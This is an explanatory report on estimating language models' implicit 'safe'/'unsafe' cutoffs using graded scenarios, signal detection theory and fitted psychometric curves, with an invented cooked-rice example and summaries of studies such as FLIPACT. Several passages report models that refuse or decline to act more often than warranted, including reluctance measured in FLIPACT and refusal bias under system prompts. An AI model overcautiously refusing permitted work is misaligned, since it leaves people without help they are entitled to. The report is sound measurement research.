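# Inferring a language model's implicit risk threshold from graded scenarios

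## What a model leaves unsaid when it calls something safe

A language model's implicit risk threshold is the level of danger at which it stops calling a situation "safe" and starts calling it "unsafe", when nobody has told it what level to use. When people ask a chatbot whether a ladder, a mole or a mushroom is safe, it usually replies with a word instead of a number, so researchers have to estimate the threshold from its answers. They write a graded series, a set of scenarios that differ in one respect and are ordered from least to most dangerous. They put each scenario to the model and look for the flip point, the point in the series where the model is equally likely to answer "safe" and "unsafe". The hard part is using the flip point to work out the cutoff, the level of risk above which the model acts as if something is unsafe.

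Suppose a user asks two models whether it is safe to walk across a lake on 12 centimetres of ice, and both answer "safe". Model A estimates a 0.5% chance that the ice will break, and would call the crossing safe at any risk below 2%. Model B estimates a 5% chance, and would call it safe at any risk below 20%. (These figures are invented and are no guide to real ice.) Model B's threshold is ten times as high as Model A's, but the user can't tell that from their identical answers.

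### Facts, estimate, cutoff

Asking about thinner ice helps less than one might expect.

| Ice thickness | Model A's estimate that it breaks | Model B's estimate that it breaks | Answer from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 cm | 0.1% | 1% | safe |
| 12 cm | 0.5% | 5% | safe |
| 8 cm | 2% | 20% | flip point |
| 4 cm | 10% | 60% | unsafe |

Both models change their verdict at 8 centimetres, although their risk cutoffs differ tenfold. If r(x) is a model's estimate of the risk at thickness x, and t is its cutoff, then the verdict changes at the thickness x* where r(x*) = t. An experimenter who records only the verdicts learns x*, but is left with one equation and two unknowns, r(x*) and t. To find the cutoff, the experimenter also needs the model's risk estimate at 8 centimetres.

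Comparing flip points can also make two models with the same cutoff look different. A Model C with Model A's 2% cutoff and Model B's more pessimistic estimates would flip somewhere between 16 and 12 centimetres. Anyone comparing flip points would call Model C more cautious than Model A, though it only estimates a higher risk from the ice.

The difference between Models A and B may not matter much for this lake, since both lead people to walk on the same ice. But it matters when the question includes the risk. If a footbridge is described as having a 10% chance of giving way, Model A answers "unsafe" and Model B answers "safe".

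A model's verdict depends on the facts of the scenario, its estimate of the risk given those facts, and the cutoff it applies to that estimate. The facts should be checked more carefully than they usually are. If a question about whether a frozen lake is safe to walk on leaves out the walker's weight or last week's weather, the model has to fill in the missing details, and two models may assume different conditions.

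In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, a study of emergency triage, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in human clinicians, who can agree on the probability of an emergency and still act differently because they weigh a missed emergency against a needless hospital visit differently. A model that cannot recognise an emergency needs better diagnostic ability, but if it recognises one and weighs the errors badly, someone needs to state the priorities. Testing only a model's default verdicts does not show which problem it has.

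One way to learn the estimate is to ask the model how likely an outcome is, in a query separate from its decision. The number it gives is called an elicited probability. Yamin and colleagues left costs and actions out of that query so that the choice the model expected to make would not bias the number. The number is still just another output, and most of the models in their study gave poorly calibrated probabilities, which did not match how often emergencies occurred.

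A cutoff can therefore mean either a level on the model's own probability scale or a real frequency of harm. Model B's cutoff is 20% by its own estimates, but if 8-centimetre ice actually breaks 2% of the time, the model calls a 2% risk safe on this lake. The 20% figure is useful for studying how the model decides, but someone about to step onto the ice needs to know the real risk.

### Sensitivity and criterion

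Signal detection theory, developed to study how observers pick out faint signals from noise, offers a second way to break verdicts into their components. It requires scenarios whose right answers the experimenter already knows, but the model doesn't have to give a probability.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows why accuracy is not enough to infer a model's threshold. The paper compares two small open models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, on When2Call, a benchmark of whether a model knows when to call an external tool. Their balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on examples that need the tool and examples that don't, was 0.65 and 0.64. Yet gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even where it should have. Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it should not have, so advice that would help one model would hurt the other.

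The theory treats each scenario as giving the judge some amount of evidence of danger. Dangerous scenarios give more on average than harmless ones, but the two bell-shaped distributions overlap. The judge answers "unsafe" whenever the evidence passes a cutoff. Sensitivity (d') is the distance between the centres of the two distributions, in units of their spread, and measures how well the judge tells dangerous cases from harmless ones. The criterion (c) is how far the cutoff lies from the midpoint between the two centres, and measures how much evidence the judge requires before answering "unsafe".

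Two rates are enough to compute both. The hit rate H is the share of dangerous scenarios that the judge calls unsafe, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of harmless scenarios that it calls unsafe:

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Take three imaginary models, each facing 100 dangerous and 100 harmless scenarios:

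| Model | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 93 | 31 | 81% | 1.97 | −0.49 |
| Permissive | 69 | 7 | 81% | 1.97 | +0.49 |
| Undiscerning | 69 | 31 | 69% | 0.99 | 0.00 |

For the Cautious model, z(0.93) is 1.476 and z(0.31) is −0.496. Its sensitivity is the difference, 1.972, and its criterion, c, is minus half the sum, −0.490. The Cautious and Permissive models are equally accurate and equally sensitive, and differ only in c. The Permissive and Undiscerning models both miss 31 dangers, but for different reasons. The Permissive model could catch more of them by lowering its criterion and accepting some false alarms. The Undiscerning model already raises 31 false alarms, and moving its criterion would reduce one kind of error only by adding too many of the other.

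The formulas break down if a model catches every danger, because z(1) is infinite. Dong and colleagues avoid this with the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of cases. A score of 100 out of 100 becomes 100.5 out of 101, which gives a z of about 2.58.

The sign of c causes confusion because it depends on which answer counts as positive. The table counts "unsafe" as positive, so a cautious model gets a negative c. If "safe" counts as positive instead, a hit is a harmless scenario called safe, and a false alarm is a dangerous scenario called safe. The Cautious model then has a hit rate of 69% and a false alarm rate of 7%. Its d' is still 1.97, but its c becomes +0.49, even though the model hasn't changed.

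Published papers differ in which answer they count as positive. Dong and colleagues count acting as positive, so a positive c means reluctance to act. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, count refusing as positive, so a lower c means more refusals. *Represented but misread* (2026), in which models judge whether a text came from a machine, treats machine-written text as the signal, so a positive c means a bias towards answering "Mensch", German for "human". A model that seldom acts and often refuses would therefore get a high c under Dong and colleagues' convention and a low one under Gupta and Tanwisuth's.

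The criterion c is a position on a scale of evidence, not a probability cutoff, and converting it to a probability also requires the share of scenarios that are dangerous. If the two distributions have equal spread, the odds that a scenario exactly at c is dangerous equal the odds of danger in the whole set multiplied by e^(d'c). With equal numbers of dangerous and harmless scenarios, that gives a probability of 28% for the Cautious model and 72% for the Permissive one. If only one scenario in ten is dangerous and the hit and false-alarm rates stay the same, the figures fall to 4% and 23%. Dong and colleagues similarly warn that a criterion estimated from yes-or-no labels depends on each benchmark's mix of examples, so criteria from different benchmarks are not comparable.

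Equal spread is an approximation. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested it on models' confidence in their answers to factual questions, using a slope that would be 1 if the spreads were equal. The slopes of instruction-tuned models ranged from 0.52 to 0.63, compared with about 0.8 in studies of human recognition memory. The simple formulas still separate models that plainly differ, such as gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, but small differences in c between models are less reliable.

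### What a cutoff implies about costs

Why would a judge use 2% and not 20%? Decision theory gives an answer for a judge who wants the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability that the situation is dangerous. Calling a dangerous situation safe costs C_miss, calling a harmless one unsafe costs C_false alarm, and a correct answer costs nothing. The answer "unsafe" is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false alarm. The answer "safe" is wrong with probability p, and its expected cost is p × C_miss. "Unsafe" is the cheaper answer when

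p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false alarm

and rearranging gives

p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, it is 1/11, or about 9%. If the two are equally bad, it is one half. If a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, the judge should not raise an alarm until the probability reaches 10/11.

In *Decision curve analysis revisited*, Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) give a threshold of the same form for medical treatment. If P is the profit from treating a sick patient and L is the loss from treating a healthy one, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds L/(L + P). This threshold depends only on the ratio of L to P, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

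The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer from a threshold how someone weighs the two harms. Vickers and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, give the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy, since 80% divided by 20% is four. By the same calculation, Model B on the frozen lake acts as if a drowning were four times as bad as a needless detour, and Model A as if it were 49 times as bad. Both ratios look too low. Yamin and colleagues use this method to infer the relative weights of errors from models' triage choices.

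The inference assumes a judge who minimises expected cost and applies one cutoff throughout, and a language model may do neither. The formula also doesn't supply a correct ratio. Rousson and Zumbrunn call the ratio typically subjective and expect it to vary between clinicians and between patients. Yamin and colleagues similarly note that a crowded city hospital, a remote clinic and an anxious parent at midnight may all reasonably want different trade-offs.

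Under the break-even formula, a judge with perfectly stable values would still use different cutoffs for different topics. The cutoff would be much lower for thin ice, which can kill, than for a stale biscuit, which cannot. A difference in cutoffs between topics therefore doesn't prove that a model is inconsistent, though a shift when only the wording changes is much harder to justify.

### "Safe" is a vague word

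In ordinary English, "safe" has no fixed boundary, though this report has so far assumed one. Égré (2026), in the encyclopedia entry *Vagueness*, analyses "tall" as "taller than t", where the word leaves t open. "Safe" similarly means that the risk is below t, and the speaker and the setting supply t. Tessler and Goodman (2019), in *The Language of Generalization*, treat sentences such as "dogs have four legs" in a similar way. Whereas "most dogs" has a fixed threshold of one half, the threshold for the bare generalisation depends on context, and they represent it as a spread of possible values.

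Words like this have borderline cases, where speakers hesitate or disagree. Égré and Spector (2024), in *Explaining vague language*, note that a speaker who has to choose between "tall" and "not tall" for a borderline person may give different answers on different occasions. If the threshold t varies around 180 centimetres with a standard deviation of 5, a man of 180 counts as tall half the time and a man of 185 about 84% of the time. The share of "tall" answers rises with height in an S shape, like the psychometric curve that experimenters fit to a model's answers. But a model with a fixed cutoff and a noisy estimate of the risk would also produce an S-shaped curve. Égré thinks that judging someone tall usually involves uncertainty about both the person's height and the threshold.

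A sharp flip is no easier to interpret. The mathematician Émile Borel, whom Égré quotes, wrote in 1907 that questions about whether such words apply are "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer". Most experiments on models require a yes or no answer. Suppose a model's probability of answering "unsafe" is 45% at 9 centimetres of ice and 55% at 7. An experimenter who always records the likelier word will see a clean break at 8, even though the two answers were almost equally likely on both sides of it. Repeated sampling would reveal this, and allowing a third answer such as "borderline" might too.

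*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes a broader pattern in which a model settles on one reading of a term that has several legitimate ones. One of the losses it lists is the grey zone, which disappears when a model forces borderline cases into a crisp label. The argument is conceptual and relies on examples, so it gives a reason to distrust a sharp flip in a model's labels but doesn't show how often that distrust is warranted.

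Unlike "tall", "safe" depends on more than one dimension. Sassoon, in *Tests of scale structure theory in dimensional and multidimensional adjectives*, argues that by default it means safe in every respect, with a separate standard for each. A neighbourhood with occasional robberies can still count as safe if they are rare enough, but one large danger makes it unsafe. Speakers can also disagree about such a word without either being provably wrong. In the frozen lake series, thickness tracks only the danger of falling through. A model that takes into account the cold or the distance to help may answer "unsafe" at 16 centimetres because of a danger that the series never varies, and its flip point would then be poor evidence of how it judges ice. Asking whether the walker is "safe from falling through" removes most of that problem, but that phrase is narrower than what people usually mean by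 "safe".

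## A worked example: how long can cooked food stand on a counter?

Suppose an experimenter wants to find how long cooked rice can stand out before a model stops calling it safe. The experimenter describes a bowl of plain rice that has stood on a kitchen counter at 21 °C for some number of hours, then asks whether it is safe to eat, allowing only the answers "safe" and "unsafe". The experimenter asks about eight durations, 20 times each, and starts a new conversation for every query because earlier scenarios can affect a model's answer. The calculations below use invented answers.

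| Hours on the counter | x = log2(hours) | "Unsafe" answers out of 20 | Number the fitted curve expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 2 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 2.58 | 15 | 15.6 |
| 8 | 3 | 18 | 18.3 |
| 12 | 3.58 | 20 | 19.6 |
| 24 | 4.58 | 20 | 20.0 |

### Fitting the curve

The last column comes from a logistic curve, a common choice of psychometric curve:

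P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(x − t)))

Increasing x by one doubles the time. The curve crosses one half at x = t, and a sets its slope. The values that make the 160 observed answers most probable are a = 2.69 and t = 2.11. The flip point is therefore 2^2.11, or about 4.3 hours. Each doubling of the time multiplies the odds of an "unsafe" answer by about 15, and the curve rises from 10% to 90% between 2.5 and 7.6 hours.

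The answers at a single level give only a rough estimate. Nine "unsafe" answers out of 20 at 4 hours are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 66%. The curve gives a more precise estimate because it pools all eight levels. The standard error of t is 0.098, which gives a 95% interval from 1.92 to 2.30, or 3.8 to 4.9 hours. The slope is much less certain, with an interval from 1.8 to 3.5.

Another way to get an interval is to simulate many new sets of answers from the fitted curve, refit each set and measure the spread of the estimates. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) uses 1,000 rounds of simulation and refitting on simulated observers. Its interval for the threshold narrows from 0.436–0.558 to 0.489–0.511 as the observers' curves get steeper. An abrupt change of answer is easier to locate than a gradual one if some of the levels lie close to it.

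The interval also depends on using a logarithmic scale for time. Fitting the same answers in plain hours puts the flip point at 4.7 hours, near the top of the interval. One argument for plain hours is that bacteria doubling at a steady rate multiply by the same factor every hour. In this example, the choice of scale matters less than the sampling noise, but it could matter more with fewer levels around the flip point.

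### Comparing the flip point with official advice

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) tells people never to leave food out of the refrigerator for more than 2 hours, or 1 hour if the temperature is above 90 °F (32 °C). The invented model answers "safe" 19 times out of 20 at 2 hours, and its flip point is more than twice the 2-hour limit.

Other authorities set different limits. UC San Diego's *Food Safety Basics* (2025) allows cooked rice only one hour between 41 and 135 °F. The NSW Food Authority, the regulator in the Australian state of New South Wales, lets people put food back in the refrigerator if it has been out for less than 2 hours. Between 2 and 4 hours they may use it but not put it back, and after 4 hours they must throw it away. The model therefore looks lax by the San Diego standard and about right by the Australian one. Under the Australian rule, the answer also depends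 on whether the question is about eating the rice or storing it, since after three hours it is safe to eat but not to keep.

Take the American limit as the standard. Why might the model flip so much later? According to the USDA, bacteria can double in as little as 20 minutes. At that rate they double 6 times in 2 hours and multiply 64-fold. A model that accepts the same 64-fold growth but believes that bacteria need 40 minutes to double would flip at 4 hours. Its cutoff matches the guideline and its belief about bacteria does not. A second model might have the doubling time right and simply tolerate far more growth, roughly 8,000-fold by 4.3 hours. (Real growth depends on temperature and usually starts slowly, so these multiples are upper limits.)

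Like Models A and B on the frozen lake, these two would give nearly the same answers, and eliciting their probabilities of illness would help to tell them apart. The guidelines alone can't distinguish them, because none of the three gives the probability of illness at its limit. An agency may also set a limit well below the point at which its own staff would call a particular bowl of rice unsafe, because the rule has to work for every kitchen and every eater.

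### Guesses and lapses

The plain logistic curve assumes that a model will always answer "safe" if the danger is low enough and always answer "unsafe" if it is high enough. Real respondents sometimes slip. Psychologists therefore add two parameters:

P(unsafe) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) / (1 + exp(−a(x − t)))

The guess rate γ is the chance of an "unsafe" answer when the danger is negligible. The lapse rate λ is the chance of a "safe" answer when the danger is obvious. A language model can make either error by misreading the prompt or by tending to give one answer word regardless of what the question means.

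A few lapses can distort the plain curve badly, making the model look much less decisive than it is. Suppose the model had answered "safe" twice about rice left out for 24 hours, with every other count unchanged. The plain curve cannot treat those two answers out of 160 as slips, so it flattens to fit them. Its slope falls from 2.7 to 2.0, and the 10% to 90% range widens from 2.5–7.6 hours to 2.1–9.4 hours. The flip point hardly moves, from 4.3 to 4.5 hours.

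Allowing a lapse rate of 5%, the share of "safe" answers at the top two levels, brings the slope back up to 2.9 and the flip point to 4.2 hours. Because the curve can now never rise above 95%, it gives 47.5% at x = t and reaches 50%, the flip point, slightly later.

Twenty queries at one level are too few to measure a lapse rate. Even 20 "unsafe" answers out of 20 are compatible with a true "unsafe" rate of 84%. The lapse rate also may not be a fixed trait of the respondent. In the simulations of *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, raising the reward for correct answers lowers the lapse rates and steepens the curve but does not change the threshold.

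### Choosing the levels

The eight durations are fixed in advance, and some contribute little. For a given slope, the answers at 3, 4 and 6 hours provide 80% of the information about the flip point. The answers at 1, 12 and 24 hours provide 3%, although they use 60 of the 160 queries.

Adaptive methods choose each new level based on the answers so far. *ALINE* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trained a neural network to do this and compared it on a psychometric task with two established methods, QUEST+ and Psi-marginal. When set to estimate the threshold and slope, the network concentrated its queries near the estimated threshold and did about as well as the other two. To estimate the guess and lapse rates, it queried extreme levels, where a wrong answer is more likely to be a slip. QUEST+, which always tries to learn all four parameters, did worse than the network at estimating these two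 rates.

Adaptive placement makes most sense when answers are hard to get, as from a tired human volunteer. Queries to a language model are usually cheap, and a search that settled around 4 hours would not reveal whether the model also calls day-old rice safe. A coarse fixed series, with extra levels added where the answers change, say at 3.5, 4.5 and 5 hours, gives most of the benefit of both fixed and adaptive placement.

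### Sampled answers or token probabilities

An experimenter who can see a model's token probabilities may not need 20 queries per level. Before it writes "safe" or "unsafe", the model assigns a probability to each, and the logarithm of their ratio can serve as the measurement. If the probabilities follow a logistic curve, this log-odds score is a straight line, a(x − t), which crosses zero at the flip point t. In the rice example, the score would be −0.30 at 4 hours and +1.28 at 6 hours.

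A word may consist of several tokens, so the experimenter has to combine their probabilities. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026) did this for one vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. The model splits HAZARD into three tokens and treats SAFE as one. The resulting labels matched its written answers on 702 of 710 images. With reasoning turned off, *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) found that labels and written answers agreed in 97 to 99% of cases for the two models that best ranked dangerous scenes above safe ones on one benchmark. If a model reasons before it answers, the probability of the final word depends on the reasoning it has just produced, so the experimenter still has to sample repeatedly.

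Token probabilities also reveal shifts too small to change a model's label. In an example from Barrios and Barrios, a user asks for camera settings to photograph moving trains, and the accompanying picture is taken either from above a rail yard or from the track itself. Qwen3.5-2B's probability of UNSAFE rises from 8.5% for the first picture to 26.9% for the second, but both figures are below 50%, so it labels both scenes SAFE. LFM2.5-VL-3B's probability rises from 1.8% to 70.4%, which changes its label to UNSAFE.

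The 50% line is a convention, and moving it shifts a model's criterion but not its sensitivity. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a vision-language model identifies only 27% of the hazards that deserve a "Red" label. Lowering the threshold on its unchanged probabilities raises that share to up to 100%. Labelling every case "Red" would also score 100%, but an average measure that penalises false alarms improved too, from 0.21 to 0.45.

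### Asking the same question twenty times

The interval of 3.8 to 4.9 hours applies to one prompt. Running that prompt 200 times per level would probably narrow the interval, but the model's answer to a different prompt about the same rice might still flip at 6 hours.

Some models hardly vary when asked the same question again. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) repeated each condition 30 times, and in two of their three tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave virtually the same risk estimate every time. Repeats like these add little information beyond the first answer. Such a model might answer "unsafe" 0 times out of 20 at every level up to 4 hours and 20 times out of 20 from 6 hours on. The best-fitting slope would then be infinite, and the flip point could be anywhere between 4 and 6 hours.

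Rewording a prompt can change a model's answers more than repeating it does. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tests models that label content safe or unsafe under a written rubric. Repeating the query changed 1.1% of Gemini-Flash's labels, and rewording the rubric without changing its meaning raised that rate by 7.6 percentage points. For GPT-5.4-mini, repetition changed 6.8% of labels and rewording added only 1.1 points. An experimenter can't tell in advance which pattern a model will show.

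If flip points for the rice scenario varied between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings, an interval for the typical wording, based on this one prompt, would run from 2.8 to 6.6 hours. It is better to write 20 versions of the scenario, ask each version once at every level, and calculate the interval by resampling whole versions. Dong and colleagues also resample whole situations. When they split their questions at random, the two halves gave very similar slopes for each model, with a reliability of 0.96. The reliability fell to 0.91 when they kept all questions about one situation in the same half. For the flip point, it fell only from 0.99 to 0.97.

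### When the fit returns a misleading number

A logistic fit will usually return a flip point even when the answers don't support one. Here are four more sets of invented answers, each with the flip point the plain curve gives.

| "Unsafe" answers out of 20 | 1 h | 2 h | 3 h | 4 h | 6 h | 8 h | 12 h | 24 h | Fitted flip point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers reverse | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 15 | 18 | 13 | 6 | 7.7 hours |
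| Answers level off | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 26 hours |
| Series stops early | 0 | 1 | 4 | – | – | – | – | – | 4.1 hours |
| Rice smells sour from 6 hours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 4.5 hours |

In the first row the model goes back to "safe" for long times, perhaps because it treats a time as long as a day as a sign that the bowl of rice was in the fridge. The share of "unsafe" answers therefore crosses one half twice, but the fitted curve can cross it only once. The curve crosses at 7.7 hours, where the model answers "unsafe" about nine times out of ten.

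Small reversals are often noise, but large ones can mean that the top level belongs to a different series. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) gave models the option of inspecting safety evidence before deploying a system. As the deduction for inspecting rose from 0 to 60 points, the models generally inspected less, but at the "Extreme" level, three of the four inspected almost every time. That level used a warning that asking for the evidence might trigger a mandatory review and cancel the project, instead of a larger deduction, so Tafveez analysed it separately.

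In the second row, the share of "unsafe" answers stops rising at about a third, and a curve with a lapse rate would show that there is no flip point. The plain curve keeps rising and crosses one half at 26 hours, just beyond the last level. This is common in practice. In 9 of the 21 models that Dong and colleagues fitted, the observed rate of "Yes" answers never reached one half, and the reported flip point is where the fitted curve crosses one half.

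The third row uses the original answers but stops at 3 hours, by which time the model has called the rice unsafe only four times out of 20. The fit still gives 4.1 hours, with an interval from 2.4 to 7.0. The estimate is good only because the invented answers follow a logistic curve. Medical researchers face the same problem when they look for the highest dose patients can tolerate. *LORDs* (2025), a paper on the design of dose-finding trials, notes that a logistic model always has a tolerated dose, but that this dose may fall outside those tested.

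The problem in the last row is the hardest to detect, because the flip point of 4.5 hours looks like the original one. To make the scenarios realistic, the experimenter has added a sour smell to the descriptions from 6 hours upwards. The model may be responding mostly to the smell rather than the time.

Published risk scales often change several things at once. In *SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a low-risk request concerns an individual and lacks practical detail, a medium-risk one targets a group, and a high-risk one promotes systemic harm or calls for wide dissemination. If a model answers low-risk requests but refuses medium-risk ones, the size of the target may be the reason. A feature that changes along with the risk level can even be irrelevant to danger. In one part of MSSBench, a benchmark of safe and unsafe scenes, Barrios and Barrios found that the unsafe pictures tended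 to be larger. A rule that classified pictures as unsafe if they had a side longer than 640 pixels was right 82.3% of the time, matching or beating six of the seven commercial models they tested. On a subset that they corrected for size, the rule did no better than chance.

### When the levels have an order but no distances

Time on a counter can be measured in hours, but most dangers have no natural unit, so researchers use levels such as low, medium and high. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026), trained annotators graded prompts and responses as Safe, Low, Medium or High. This scale merges pairs of levels from an older 0-to-7 scale, with 0 and 1 becoming Safe, 2 and 3 Low, 4 and 5 Medium, and 6 and 7 High.

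Merging the 0 to 7 severity scores into four levels hides how sharply a model switches from "safe" to "unsafe". Suppose one model always answers "safe" at a severity of 4 and "unsafe" at 5, while another answers at random at both scores. The 0 to 7 scale shows this difference, but if the two scores are equally common, both models call about half of the Medium cases unsafe on the four-level scale.

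It is also meaningless to place a flip point partway between two ordered levels. In *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark for robots and other embodied agents, two language models rate each hazard from 1 to 10. The benchmark averages their ratings and sorts the hazards into low, moderate, high and severe levels, which start at 1, 4, 7 and 8.5. The lower two levels each span 3 points and the upper two each span 1.5. Suppose a model calls 30% of moderate hazards and 70% of high ones unsafe. If we number the levels 1 to 4, its flip point is 2.5, which looks like the boundary between moderate and high. If we instead place each level at its midpoint on the original scale, the flip point is about 6.6, which is inside the moderate range. The original ratings are also only two models' opinions, though human judges put 28 of 30 pairs of hazards in the same order.

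People also disagree about which severity level a case belongs to. In the study by Hu and colleagues, two annotators independently labelled 571 of the 1,250 records. The researchers settled disagreements by discussion but still report some subjectivity at the boundaries between levels. Misplaced cases make the change in a model's answers look less sharp. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) points out that nobody can observe true severity directly. Researchers have to take it from written guidelines or from the crowd's combined judgement, and the two may not agree.

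An ordered scale can still show the levels between which a model's behaviour changes. Tafveez used four levels of severity and found that OpenAI's o3 inspected the evidence in 15% of runs when the possible harm was negligible and in 89% when it was high. Across the models, most of the change came between low and medium severity. That result holds however far apart the two levels are, and researchers can use it to compare models that saw the same scenarios, but it doesn't measure how much harm a model will accept.

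### What researchers have measured so far

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have fitted a psychometric curve directly to models' "safe" and "unsafe" labels on a graded series of hazards, but researchers have used the method on related questions. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) fits logistic curves to a model's judgements of contrast, size and shape, with up to 63,500 trials in one task. Sun and colleagues fitted curves relating models' own risk ratings to their choices among five courses of action in drone navigation, emergency triage and investing. Using the models' own ratings brings them closer to the cutoff than a series of external facts would, but their summary score averages the five choices as if the steps between them were equal.

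Zhou's study of construction sites is the closest to the rice experiment. It has hazard labels and a physical scale but no fitted curve. Zhou took 355 photographs of excavators, removed the workers, and pasted one worker back into each scene, once near the machine and once farther away. Zhou measured danger by the distance between the worker and the excavator, in units of the excavator's size in the picture. In the prompt, Zhou asked whether the worker was inside the excavator's operating zone or close enough to be struck, and allowed only the answers HAZARD and SAFE.

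| Worker's distance from the excavator | Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers HAZARD |
|---|---|
| Near (median 0.8) | 84.5% |
| 0.8–1.6 | 77.5% |
| 1.6–2.2 | 78.7% |
| 2.2–3.5 | 73.9% |
| 3.5–20.6 | 66.3% |
| No worker in the scene | 11.0% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate of HAZARD answers falls below 50% only when there is no worker in the picture, and removing the worker changes the kind of scene, not the distance. A logistic curve fitted to Qwen's answers would put the flip point beyond nearly all of the tested distances, and that estimate would come from the assumed shape of the curve. InternVL3.5-8B answered HAZARD to every picture, including all 710 with a worker.

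Both models usually gave the nearer worker the higher hazard score, Qwen in 78.6% of pairs and InternVL in 73.2%. But placing a worker anywhere in the scene raised Qwen's score 2.4 times as much as moving the worker from far to near. Zhou concludes that both models rely more on a learned association between workers, excavators and danger than on the worker's position.

The study has weaknesses as a measurement of a flip point. Each scene supplies only one far picture, so the four distance bands differ in scene as well as distance. Distance in a photograph is also only a rough guide to distance on the ground. When asked directly, Qwen confirmed seeing a worker in only 54.6% of the far pictures, though a missed worker ought to produce more SAFE answers, not fewer. The result also depends on the pictures. Qwen answered HAZARD for 48% of a separate set of 50 unedited photographs with distant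 workers, while in another set it did so for 62 of 70 scenes that broke no safety rule. Moving the same worker through eight distances in every scene would turn Zhou's pairs into a graded series.

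## FLIPACT: 44 open models on a scale computed by rule

Zhou could measure danger on a construction site by the distance between a worker and an excavator. Most decisions involve nothing so easy to measure, so Dong and colleagues calculated a scale. Each question in their test, FLIPACT, describes a physical problem and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is wise. A formula scores how much the tool would help, from −3 (it makes things much worse) to +3. The researchers gave 1,880 of these questions to 44 open models, whose weights anyone can download, and fitted a psychometric curve to each model's answers.

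FLIPACT tests judgments about whether an action is wise, which can differ from judgments about whether a situation is safe. For example, advising against running a dehumidifier in a dangerously wet room discourages action without making anyone safer. FLIPACT therefore can't locate a model's boundary for "safe", but it does test the method by showing whether a flip point reflects a cutoff on the evidence and whether that point carries over to other tasks.

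### How the score works

Every question places an object on a physical axis, such as temperature or moisture, where 0 is the normal state. The object's state v is a whole number, and the question conveys its size with an adverb: "slightly" for 1, "very" for 2 and "dangerously" for 3. A tool has a direction δ, which is +1 or −1, and a strength μ of 1, 2 or 3. Using the tool moves the object from v to v + δμ. The score is the distance by which this brings the object closer to normal:

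ΔU = |v| − |v + δμ|

The right answer is Yes if ΔU is above zero and No otherwise, and this boundary is the same for every model.

In a very dry room, v is −2. A humidifier adds 2 steps and brings the room to 0, so the score is 2 − 0 = +2. An industrial dehumidifier removes 3 steps and leaves the room at −5, so the score is 2 − 5 = −3. In a dangerously wet room, the dehumidifier helps and the humidifier does harm.

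| Room | Humidifier (adds 2) | Industrial dehumidifier (removes 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Very dry (v = −2) | moves to 0, score +2, Yes | moves to −5, score −3, No |
| Dangerously wet (v = +3) | moves to +5, score −2, No | moves to 0, score +3, Yes |

All four questions require knowing what each tool does and what each room needs. Whether a tool is a wise choice depends only on the state of the room. A model that answers Yes to the humidifier in both rooms isn't using that knowledge to answer, even if it has learned what a humidifier is for. The main set has 840 questions in complete groups of four like this one.

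A score of zero means the tool overshoots. If someone is slightly hot (v = +1), an ice bath cools them by 2 steps and leaves them slightly cold (v = −1). They are no closer to normal, so the answer under the rule is No.

Two language models annotated the direction and strength of each tool, and the formula computed the right answers from those annotations. When a third model re-annotated 150 tools, it never differed by more than one step of strength, but it chose exactly the same step for only two thirds of them. The researchers then altered the strengths until a quarter of the right answers changed. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and the models looked more ready to act under the altered scores, so annotation errors are unlikely to explain the reluctance the researchers found. A bigger gap is that no people took the test, so nobody knows where a human curve would cross one half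 on these questions.

### Which fits count

The fitted curve has the same form as the one for the bowl of rice:

P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ΔU − τ)))

Dong and colleagues measure sensitivity by the slope a and call the flip point τ the criterion. If τ is positive, the model answers Yes less often than the rule warrants, and they call this conservative.

The researchers also set rules for when to trust a fitted flip point. A flip point is estimable if the slope is at least 0.15 and the standard error of τ is at most 2. The small model gemma-2-2b fails with a slope of 0.05, so its odds of saying Yes rise by only about a third across the whole scale. A flip point is well determined if it also lies between −3 and +3, the range of the scores. If it lies outside that range, they report only whether it is above +3 or below −3.

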